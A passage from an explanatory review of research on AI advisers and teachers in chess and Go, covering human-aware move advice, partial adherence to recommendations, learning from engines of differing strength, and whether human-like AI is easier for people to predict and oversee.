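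If the assistant can intervene several times, Q only approximates a move's value, because the assistant may also choose some of the later moves. If it will choose the player's next move with probability *q*, move A is worth 0.45 + 0.35q and move B 0.60 + 0.05q, so A becomes the better recommendation once *q* exceeds one half. An exact calculation would have to account for all the assistant's future interventions, which depend on the calculation. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by continuing to use the human Q. The error should be small if the assistant rarely intervenes.

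### Advice for simulated players

Narayanan and colleagues estimated the policy and the value function with a Leela network that they trained further on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. The network takes the player's rating as input. They use the name Valuemax for the strategy of playing the move with the highest human value.

They then drew 100,000 random positions from real games at each of five ratings. For each position, they compared the player's move with the moves Stockfish and Valuemax chose. After each of these moves, the model played out the game 64 times, taking both sides at the original player's rating.

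Valuemax did best at every level, beating Stockfish's advice by a little over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. Stronger players make fewer mistakes after playing Stockfish's move, so allowing for those mistakes helps them less.

In another simulation, the assistant followed whole games and intervened whenever the predicted gain exceeded a threshold, so lowering the threshold made it intervene more often. At a rating of 800, Valuemax's advice beat Stockfish's when the assistant chose up to half of the player's moves. At 2400, it was ahead only when the assistant chose up to about 5% of them. With more frequent interventions, Stockfish's advice was better at every rating, as the calculation with *q* would suggest, because a difficult follow-up matters less when the assistant is likely to provide it.

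Narayanan and colleagues also looked at where Valuemax intervened when it chose about 5% of the moves. For players rated 800, positions with an especially weak enemy king were 19 percentage points more common among the interventions than elsewhere. This pattern faded at higher ratings, perhaps because weak players need help to finish an attack, while stronger players already know how to deliver checkmate.

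These simulations test the method on players who behave exactly as the model predicts. If the model is wrong about which follow-ups people miss, both the advice and the simulated results will be wrong in the same way.

### A test with 20 chess players

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 people through local chess clubs, with ratings from 800 to 2400 after adjusting for differences between websites. Each person played 30 blitz games against the human-like model. Each game began with one move already made, which was chosen by Valuemax in ten games, by Stockfish in ten and by a human in ten.

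Participants rated below 2000 scored significantly better after Valuemax's move than after either of the others. The advantage was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings, but there was no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish at the highest.

The gaps are much larger than in the simulations because Narayanan and colleagues chose only positions where the model predicted that Valuemax's move would be at least 20 points better than either Stockfish's move or letting the player choose. They estimated that detecting a difference with random positions could have required tens of thousands of games.

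Positions like these must be fairly rare, because Valuemax's move never has a lower predicted value than Stockfish's and its average predicted lead is small. If that average is about 2.5 points, as the simulations suggest for the weakest players, at most one position in eight can have a lead of 20 points or more. If it is 0.3 points, at most one in 67 can. The experiment is good evidence that weaker players benefit when the model predicts a large difference, but it doesn't measure how much Valuemax would improve their results in ordinary games.

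The result for the strongest players is less certain. Only seven participants were rated between 2000 and 2400, and together they played about 70 games with each kind of move. The margin of error is roughly 17 points either way, so a moderate advantage for Valuemax could have gone unnoticed. Still, the predicted advantage of at least 20 points was probably too high.

The overestimate may arise because the model, like Allie without search, misses what strong players can calculate, and so predicts that they will mishandle Stockfish's move more often than they do. Narayanan and colleagues similarly suggest that their simulations may underestimate the value of Stockfish's advice at high ratings. The model also played as the opponent, and if it was too weak at those ratings, strong participants may have been able to win after either move.

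Using the model as the opponent causes another difficulty. The human value function assumes that both sides make human mistakes, so Valuemax can choose a move because it makes the player's task easier or because the opponent is likely to answer it badly. The study didn't separate these effects. In the coin-toss game, the look-ahead agent lost more than half its rating advantage when it stopped setting traps. People of the same rating as the model would probably fall for many of the same traps, but a stronger opponent might not.

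Finally, the participants could not refuse the advice, because Narayanan and colleagues wanted to compare the moves themselves. An ordinary adviser has to allow for people who accept some suggestions and reject others.

### Advice that people only partly follow

People often override algorithms. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, reducing profitability by about 6%. They represent such behaviour as a mixture:

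π_effective = θ · π_advice + (1 − θ) · π_usual.

Here θ is the adherence level. At θ = 1 the person always follows the advice, and at θ = 0 they always do what they would have done anyway. A mixture of the two can produce a worse result than either one alone.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a simple example. A user can go left and collect 0.5, or go right and face a second choice, where going right earns 1 and going left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user always goes left at the start, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

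Suppose that the assistant recommends the best plan and the user accepts each suggestion with probability θ. The user reaches the second choice with probability θ and then earns θ on average, so the expected reward is

θ² + (1 − θ)/2.

At θ = 0.25 this is 0.44, less than the 0.5 the user would earn without help. The advice improves the result only if the user accepts it more than half the time. Someone who accepts the first suggestion but rejects the second is like a chess player who plays Stockfish's move and then misses the follow-up.

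Following advice most of the time can be worse than ignoring it. In an example by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the best policy earns 0.55 and the person's usual policy earns 0.50, but following the best policy 90% of the time earns only 0.455. The advice leads the person into a situation they would normally avoid, where their usual choice is disastrous. They also prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the loss is as large as you like.

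To account for the person's deviations from its advice, the assistant solves a modified problem in which the person takes each recommended action with probability θ and otherwise acts as usual. If θ and the person's usual policy are known, this advice is never worse than giving none. The best recommendations change in steps as θ falls. Near θ = 1, they are the same as for a perfectly obedient person, and near θ = 0, the best advice is to carry on as usual.

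Grand-Clément and Pauphilet applied this method to a simulated machine that an operator can repair or leave running. For an operator who would otherwise never repair it, ordinary optimal advice remained best as long as θ was at least 0.88. Below that, ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by up to 13%. For an operator with more sensible habits, the loss was at most 4%. The loss from ignoring partial adherence therefore depends heavily on what people do when they reject the advice.

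In practice, an assistant would have to estimate θ. Dieckow and Murena built one that learns a user's behavior from which suggestions they accept or reject. In a simulated navigation task, it did better than optimal advice when users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions. In their sensitivity test, performance dropped most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. Neither paper tested its method with people.

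Both papers' main examples also use a fixed adherence level, which treats people as equally likely to accept any suggestion. People may instead accept an obvious suggestion and reject a strange one. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) report experiments in two settings where optimal advice did not always improve people's strategies the most. They recommend that the less intuitive the optimal advice is, the further the advice given should move from it.

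### Tips for running a virtual kitchen

A much larger experiment with people complicates this recommendation. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) designed a game inspired by Overcooked, in which participants manage virtual kitchen workers and try to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated in as few time steps as possible. Leaving a worker idle is sometimes better than giving them a task they do slowly.

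Instead of recommending individual actions, the program looks for one short rule that would help throughout the game. It takes records of earlier players and works out how the value would change if they had followed the rule wherever it applied:

Σ [Q*(s, action under the rule) − Q*(s, action the person took)].

Q* is the value of an action if the person plays perfectly afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues criticise this assumption of perfect play. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a person can follow an optimal tip and still do worse because of poor decisions later.

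They tested the tips with 1,317 people in an ordinary kitchen and 1,011 in a harder version. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and the participants played four more rounds with only a sous-chef and a server. They received one of three tips for these rounds, or no tip:

- The program's tip was "Server should cook twice". It is correct but surprising, because the server cooks slowly.
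- Earlier players most often recommended "Server should cook once", which is more intuitive but rules out the best strategy.
- A simpler program, which looked for frequent differences between human and optimal play, produced "Sous-chef should plate twice". This is also part of the best strategy.

People who received the program's tip did best. They needed an average of 37.1 steps in the final round, where the minimum was 34, and 19% of them played perfectly, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. They were less likely to follow their tip than people who received the more intuitive one, but they still did better.

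The tip about plating was correct, but it made people slower than having no tip. Bastani and colleagues think people struggled to fit it into the rest of their strategy. Plating comes late, and the main bottleneck was cooking. This is evidence from real people that a correct instruction can do harm if the person following it doesn't know what else to change.

The program's tip assumed perfect play, but it probably still worked because people had four rounds to learn how to use it. The share who followed it more than doubled over those rounds. People also discovered other parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them, such as having the server chop once. The equivalent in the chess example would be a player practising until they found A's follow-up more than 60% of the time. Narayanan and colleagues gave their participants no comparable chance to practise.

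Some people never learned to use the tip. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, includes comments from participants. One ignored the tip at first because the server was slow, then tried it after running into trouble and "came out ahead". Another tried it twice, did badly both times and gave up.

In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues tried to increase compliance with the same tip. Paying people to follow it for two rounds increased compliance in the final round by 18%, even though the payments had stopped, but improved performance by only 0.4 steps. Paying people and telling them that high-performing players had followed the tip increased compliance by 13% but made practically no difference to performance. Persuading people to accept good advice evidently doesn't ensure that they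 will know how to continue.

### Letting people choose from a shorter list

An assistant can also rule out bad choices and let the person decide among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game set in a forest made up of a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires may spread.

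A program trained through reinforcement learning scores every burning tile from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The player may choose only tiles that score within ε of the best, with a little random variation in the cut-off. At ε = 1 all the burning tiles are available, and at ε = 0 the program practically makes the decision. With ε = 0.1 and scores of 1, 0.93 and 0.6, the player could usually choose between the first two tiles.

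Players did best when ε was around 0.1. Measured by how much of the forest caught fire, their results were about 30% better than those of people playing without help and 2.3% better than the program's own, even though the program was much better than people playing alone. This synergy involved real people, unlike that of the simulated chess centaurs.

Straitouri and colleagues find the right ε from the results alone, without a model of how people play. Because of the random variation, a small change in ε changes the average result only slightly, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. Their search divides the range into intervals, tests the middle of each, discards those with poor results and divides the rest again. On the data from the experiment, it found the best setting in fewer trials than an evenly spaced search.

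The lead over the program is small, and the experiment covers only one simple game. The lead also depends on the program being imperfect, since departing from a perfect program's choices could not improve the average result. In chess, a list containing both moves A and B would still let a player pick the one they knew how to follow up.

People may also object to losing options, particularly when they have information the program lacks. The participants could not override the list. Straitouri and colleagues used the same ε throughout each game, although more freedom might be useful in some situations than in others. Because the program narrowed the choice at every step, the experiment doesn't show how well people would do if the help stopped partway through.

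## Do people learn more from an AI near their own level or from a superhuman one?

A player who follows an engine's advice may play a better move, but they have learned only if they play better later without help. Most experiments on advice don't test this. For example, the chess players who scored more after a well-chosen first move never had to find such a move themselves. To measure learning, researchers have to test people without the engine in positions they haven't practised, because people can rely on memory in familiar ones.

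### What a model of the learner's level can offer

Stockfish can show a club player every mistake in a game and how much each one worsened the position, but the size of a mistake is a poor guide to whether the player could learn to avoid it. Maia Chess argues that a human-like engine could help by separating predictable mistakes from random ones. If the model for the player's level gives a blunder a high probability, similar players often make it, so it probably reflects a gap in understanding. If the model gives it a very low probability, it was more likely a lapse of attention, and studying the position may do little to prevent another.

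Models of several levels can also help a player choose what to learn next. The capture in the position with the white pawn on b5 is a sensible lesson for somebody rated 1400, because Maia predicts that players just one level higher will find it. An idea that most players rated 2200 still miss is probably too advanced for that player, even if missing it is a bigger mistake.

The third argument is that a human-like engine can give learners an evenly matched game and make the mistakes their real opponents make, so that they can practise punishing those mistakes.

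In 2020, users could play three versions of Maia on Lichess, for ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. The team also planned tools that would find repeated, predictable mistakes in a user's games and produce personalised puzzles. Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, the project's current home page, offers a single model for any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. It recommends human-like engines for training, game analysis and coaching, but gives no evidence that users improve. The experiments on skill-compatible agents tested them as teammates of simulated players, not as teachers, and the agents were much stronger than their partners. The page nonetheless describes this research as explaining how to build training bots that play at the user's level.

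A model of the learner's level is also unreliable for evaluating moves. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven common tactics, such as forks and pins, as logical rules that suggest moves. They measured how far the suggestions fell short of an engine's best moves. Five of the seven tactics did better than random moves when the engine was Maia 1100, but all seven did worse than random when it was Stockfish. The rules were crude, but the disagreement shows why a teacher needs a strong engine as well. Maia can predict that a player will advance the pawn to b6, but establishing that the advance is a mistake requires a stronger engine.

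Krishnan and Martens also proposed adding tactics to Maia 1100 and counting its wins to test whether the tactics are worth learning. This would show whether the tactics improve a beginner's moves when applied perfectly, but not whether a beginner could learn to apply them.

### Choosing puzzles from 1.5 billion attempts

Another approach is to match the exercises to the learner. Chess websites offer puzzles, positions in which the user has to find one or more correct moves. Chess.com gives each puzzle a rating and normally picks one at random from those within 200 points of the user's puzzle rating, moving to easier ones after failures. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) used a year of the site's records, covering 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million users, to look for a better selection rule.

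Offline reinforcement learning works from recorded choices and their results, so the program never tries its own choices on anybody during training. Here it receives a user's recent history and recommends the next puzzle. The reward for each puzzle is

r = (c/N) · exp(0.002 · (R_puzzle − R_user)),

where the user found *c* of the *N* correct moves and the R's are the two ratings. Solving a puzzle at one's own level earns 1, and solving one rated 200 points higher earns 1.49. Finding half the moves in a puzzle rated 350 points higher also earns about 1.

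The program tries to make each puzzle's probability proportional to

π_site(a) · exp((Q(a) − V)/β),

where π_site is Chess.com's existing policy and Q(a) − V is the extra reward expected from puzzle *a*. This is the formula from KL-regularised search, with the website's habits in place of human moves. It discourages the program from recommending puzzles about which the records contain little evidence.

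Nie and colleagues used records from users the program hadn't trained on to estimate how well it would do, giving more weight to the puzzles it would have been more likely to choose. The table gives the estimated total rewards.

| User's puzzle rating | Chess.com's choices | The program's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

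The gains below a rating of 1000 are statistically significant, and there is no clear gain above that. But the reward measures success during practice, not how well anyone plays afterwards. A program could increase the reward by finding puzzles that are easier than their ratings indicate, which would teach beginners very little.

The largest estimate also looks too high. It covers 32 puzzles. If Chess.com never offers a puzzle rated more than 200 points above the user, even a perfect solver would earn at most 32 × 1.49, or about 48. Either the site sometimes went outside that range or the estimation method produces values that are too high. Nie and colleagues acknowledge accepting some bias to make their estimates less variable.

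Nie and colleagues also used language models to judge the puzzles, after calibrating them on ratings by eight strong players. The models rated the program's choices as slightly more fun than Chess.com's, by about 5 points out of 100, but no more informative. The researchers write that a randomised trial would be ideal, but that recruiting enough players would be hard and a measurable difference might take a long time to appear. Their work is a promising way to choose exercises, but there is no evidence yet that it helps learners improve faster.

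### Chess computers as training partners

Evidence about learning from stronger programs goes back to the first home chess computers, which went on sale in the West in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to study about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

Western European players gained on Soviet players after 1977 and lost that advantage after 1989, as we would expect if chess computers help people learn. Access to the computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, enough to increase a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The average includes everyone in a region with access, whether or not they owned a computer, so the effect on users was probably larger.

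Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited. Early models played at amateur level at best, while later ones reached grandmaster strength and beyond. For these weaker players, the benefit grew as the machines improved. Stronger programs may teach more, but chess computers were also becoming more common, so the increase may partly reflect wider use.

Players who lived where there were fewer chess events benefited more, and players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. Both findings suggest that the computers helped by replacing scarce human training partners. Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, but a general economic or social difference would not easily explain why only players weaker than the machines improved. Early computers always opened the same way when they played White, so people usually took White against them.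 Gaessler and Piezunka therefore checked whether people improved more with White. The improvement appeared larger with White, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Players who could train with computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, probably because the machines rarely made the careless mistakes that people make. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a program might be a better training partner if it occasionally blundered like a person. Human-like engines are designed to do this, but nobody has tested whether practising against one restores a player's ability to exploit blunders.

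The study gives less support to practising against an engine at exactly one's own level, because players gained no clear benefit from computers no stronger than themselves. Those computers weren't human-like, so a human-like engine such as Maia might do better. Still, setting a practice opponent somewhat above the learner's rating would be reasonable.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

No Go program was stronger than professional players until AlphaGo, and none was available to the public until February 2017, when an update to the Go program Leela adopted a similar method. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves from 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. Tournament rules forbid computer help, so any improvement had to come from what players had learned beforehand.

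For each player's first 15 moves, they calculated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move found by Leela Zero, a later superhuman program. Before February 2017, the average shortfall was 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards it was 0.76 points (31%) smaller, which adds up to about 11 points over 15 moves. The number of serious errors fell by 34%, and the size of the worst mistake in a game fell by 22%.

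Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Weaker professionals gained the most, improving by up to 49%, but even the top tenth improved by up to 45%. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, was far weaker than the professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement after its release in 2015. Like the chess results, this suggests that players learn mainly from programs stronger than they are.

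Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the new programs and no group of players unaffected by them, so they compared groups likely to have used them more and less. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. These comparisons make it likely that the programs caused much of the improvement, but younger players may simply learn faster from any new source, including one another. The measure also counts a move as good if a superhuman engine rates it highly, so playing more like an engine counts as improvement almost by definition. The younger players' extra wins are independent evidence, but they show only that the younger players gained on the older ones.

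*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites earlier research on Go that came closer to having a control group. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to open-source Go programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. However, military service may have held the soldiers back in other ways.

Professionals seem to have learned mostly by analysing with the programs. A Go program shows several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation, whereas early chess computers gave only a single move. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, called studying these probabilities "the new way I learn". *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that observing an AI's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. The timing also fits, because the quality of play stayed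 flat after AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and rose only when players had their own programs to consult.

### Memory or understanding?

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether memorising the engine's moves could explain professionals' improved openings. They analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best move the engine could find. By this measure, the quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

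The researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all previously recorded sequences by move 21. Finally, they found improvement in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line, where a memorised sequence would be of no use.

Players had therefore learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, but the tests can't show exactly what. A player might have memorised a few local patterns that are useful in many positions without understanding the reasons for the engine's moves.

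Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence never recorded before. This move came earlier in games after 2016. To check that players weren't just copying discoveries the programs had made in private study, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dating them just before the change, and got almost the same result.

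Novel moves also improved more than ordinary ones after superhuman AI appeared. Before then, a novel move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Ordinary moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their decisions, but they leave open whether one caused the other. Players who had become stronger for another reason might also have found better new moves.

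### More complex games, but perhaps more alike

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how the style of professional play changed. They treated each position as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. KataGo estimated who would end up owning each part of the board, before and after a stone was added at a random point. Two parts were strongly linked if they were close together and their expected ownership tended to change together. "Strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links, and it is high when many parts of the board depend on one another.

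Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, toward the level seen in games between strong programs. General improvement doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as skill increases among players ranked from 18 kyu to 9 dan. High tension in beginners' games comes from crowded local fights, while in modern professional games it comes from unresolved situations across the whole board.

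The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, including early versions of Crazy Stone, appeared at about that time. But these programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional moves after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. The sharper rise from 2016 to 2019 is more consistent with AI's influence, but tension measures how complicated the games are, not how well people play them. Human error rates in balanced positions still rise steadily through the late middlegame, while those of programs seem to stay low.

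There may also be a drawback to everyone learning from the same AI. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that links AI in board games to convergence on fewer patterns. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professional Go players' moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people are copying AI solutions and passing them on.

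Professionals' play can converge even as novelty rises. Suppose most professionals replace several traditional corner patterns with the same new one, as many seem to have done with the early 3-3 invasion. While they are switching, their games leave the old sequences sooner, so novelty rises even though fewer patterns remain in regular use. The change probably still helps the individual player, but it could mean that fewer people across the game explore ideas the engines undervalue.

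### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, ideas that a superhuman engine had found and human players had not.

The first step was to find the ideas inside AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero searches, it compares a preferred line of play with inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's internal numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line and of an inferior line. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector **v** that solves

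minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · z⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · z⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every step. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in **v**, keeps the concept simple by setting most of its entries to zero. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something.

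To find which vectors were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues first tried them on a weaker student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in less than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27% of the rest because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

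One of the surviving concepts involves quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better.

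Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanations in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The final puzzles were new, so the improvement meets the basic test of learning. However, no comparison group studied other positions, and the first round may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas, and they call the experiment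 a proof of concept. The experiment didn't test whether the lessons lasted or helped in real games.

The experiment combines features of both kinds of teacher, since Schut and colleagues took ideas from a superhuman engine and selected them by whether a much weaker neural network could learn them. A similar combination might suit a club player, with Stockfish finding the mistakes and a human-like engine such as Maia selecting which ones to work on. But nobody has shown that a person rated 1100 can learn the concepts that Maia can.

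### The trial that would decide it

None of these studies gave some learners a skill-matched engine and others a superhuman one, then compared how well they played on their own. The strongest evidence for superhuman teachers comes from professionals, who have few stronger people to learn from and can work out why an engine's move is good. A beginner may find the engine's analysis useless. The case for skill-matched teaching is strongest for beginners and club players, but it is based mainly on how well models predict people's moves.

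A useful trial would recruit players of widely different ratings and vary two things separately, since an engine can be an opponent or an analyst:

- **Opponent:** half the players would practise against a human-like engine set slightly above their rating, and half against Stockfish at full strength.
- **Analysis:** half of each group would receive Stockfish's full analysis of their games. The other half would receive the same analysis limited to mistakes that a human-like model expects slightly stronger players to avoid.

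Everyone would get the same amount of practice time for several months. A fifth group could keep up its usual practice, to show whether any of the engines helped. The main outcome should be how well people play without help against unfamiliar human opponents, some weeks after the training ends. Testing people against Maia or Stockfish would favour those who had practised against it, and scoring their moves by agreement with an engine would favour those who had studied its choices. The researchers could also test how often players punish a blunder, to see whether a human-like opponent prevents the weakness that Gaessler and Piezunka found. They should include everyone they assigned in the results, even those who give up, because losing every game to Stockfish may drive people away.

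If players' ratings typically change by about 80 points in either direction over the period, the trial would need about 320 people across its four main groups to detect a 25-point difference between the two kinds of opponent with 80% power. It would need about 1,660 to detect an 11-point difference, which is the average effect of access to chess computers. Finding out whether the better teacher depends on the learner's level would take even more people, but a large chess website could probably recruit that many.

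## Is a human-like AI easier to predict and to oversee?

People who work with an AI often have to supervise it too, which means allowing its good decisions and stopping its bad ones. Three properties could make this easier. An AI is predictable if an observer can guess its next action, legible if they can work out its aim from its actions, and overseeable if they can spot a bad action and correct it.

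### Three properties that come apart

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated predictability from legibility for robots that work beside people. Suppose that a robot arm is reaching for the left one of two cups. Somebody who knew the target would expect it to move in a straight line. But if the arm swung out to the left first, somebody who didn't know the target could guess it sooner. In symbols,

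predictability = P(action | aim), legibility = P(aim | action).

An observer who knows a robot's goal can predict its motion, and one who doesn't can try to infer the goal from the motion. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that making a motion easier to predict can make the goal harder to infer, and vice versa.

The same thing happens in chess. Suppose Black has just captured a piece, and White is equally likely to be planning an attack on the black king or an advance on the other side of the board. If White recaptures 90% of the time under either plan, the recapture is easy to predict but doesn't show which plan White has. Now suppose White pushes a pawn towards the black king 5% of the time when planning the attack and 0.5% of the time otherwise. Few observers would predict the push, but seeing it raises the probability that White is planning the attack from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05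 + 0.005), or 91%.

A move can be easy to predict and understand but still hard to oversee. In the position with the white pawn on b5, a player rated 1100 will probably advance it to b6, with the obvious aim of attacking the queen. An overseer rated 1100 would probably approve the move for the same reason, while one rated 1600 would be more likely to stop it. Conversely, when a weakened Stockfish leaves a bishop where a pawn can take it, nobody would predict the move or see a purpose in it, but almost anybody could correct it.

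### Why human-like play might help

An overseer who has watched many people advance the pawn to b6 knows to check for that mistake, but would have no such experience with an alien engine's errors. An overseer should also find it easier to take over from a human-like engine. Hamade and colleagues define a move as interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to follow it up. An engine that reliably plays at a 1500 rating also has known limits, so an overseer can decide in advance which positions are too difficult for it.

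So far, the case that a human-like AI is easier to predict and oversee rests mostly on argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their introduction that matching an AI's skill to people's "could prove valuable" where imperfect humans have to oversee superhuman systems, but their trial of Allie measured playing strength and enjoyment. Hamade and colleagues tested whether copies of Maia could follow up a move, and no person had to predict or correct anything.

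There is some direct evidence that people are good at predicting other people. In an experiment from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched recorded matches of unfamiliar games and predicted the next move. They assigned about as much probability to the moves players actually made as did a computer model of how people approach new games. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for a generative AI's. People seem to have based both sets of predictions partly on what they would choose themselves, and to about the same extent. This approach would work better for an AI that chose as people do, but the experiment did not include one.

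A direct test would ask chess players to predict Maia's or Stockfish's move in a given position. Nobody seems to have published one, but move-matching accuracy gives a rough idea of the result. If observers expect the engine to play the move they would play themselves, they are right whenever the two moves match. In the 2020 experiments, that would be 33% to 41% of the time for Stockfish and just over half the time for the Maia network at the observer's level. The gain is modest, and it assumes that Maia always plays its most probable move. If Maia samples its moves, they match less often, and much of the gain might disappear. An observer who knew either engine well could predict its moves more accurately than this.

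### Learning when an AI goes wrong

An overseer doesn't need to predict every action, as long as they know when to distrust the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this. Online workers watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along a virtual assembly line, while an AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that found the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

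The researchers made the rule for defects random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. In one condition, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

Teams did better when a single rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as one for red squares and one for small circles. They did worse when the objects had more features to keep track of. Workers improved with practice when Marvin made errors only on objects covered by the rule, even if it sometimes got those objects right. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of all the others, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore produce different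 team results.

Each condition had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Doing so may also have removed some who tried but failed to learn the pattern, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

The experiment only partly supports the case for human-like AI. Marvin's errors followed arbitrary rules, so workers couldn't use what they knew about human mistakes. The simplicity and consistency of the errors helped them instead. An excellent engine that overlooked every knight fork (a knight's attack on two pieces at once) would not play like a human, but it would be easy to supervise. Maia's errors are familiar but less consistent. If it samples its moves, it may advance the pawn to b6 in one game and capture on a6 in the next. An engine that blunders at random is close to the worst case, because its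 errors can occur anywhere.

Bansal and colleagues also warn against changing where an AI makes mistakes. In their earlier experiments, replacing an AI with a more accurate one could make the human-AI team perform worse if the new version failed where people had learned to trust the old one. The same could happen when developers release a stronger version of a game engine.

Other evidence on people's understanding of AI is mixed. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2021) reports that people who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities, but winning may have improved their estimates rather than better estimates helping them win. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read how the system worked understood it better than those who had read only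 what it did, but their letters contained more errors. They also found the assistant more usable, which may have made them less careful. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Trust that the AI hasn't earned

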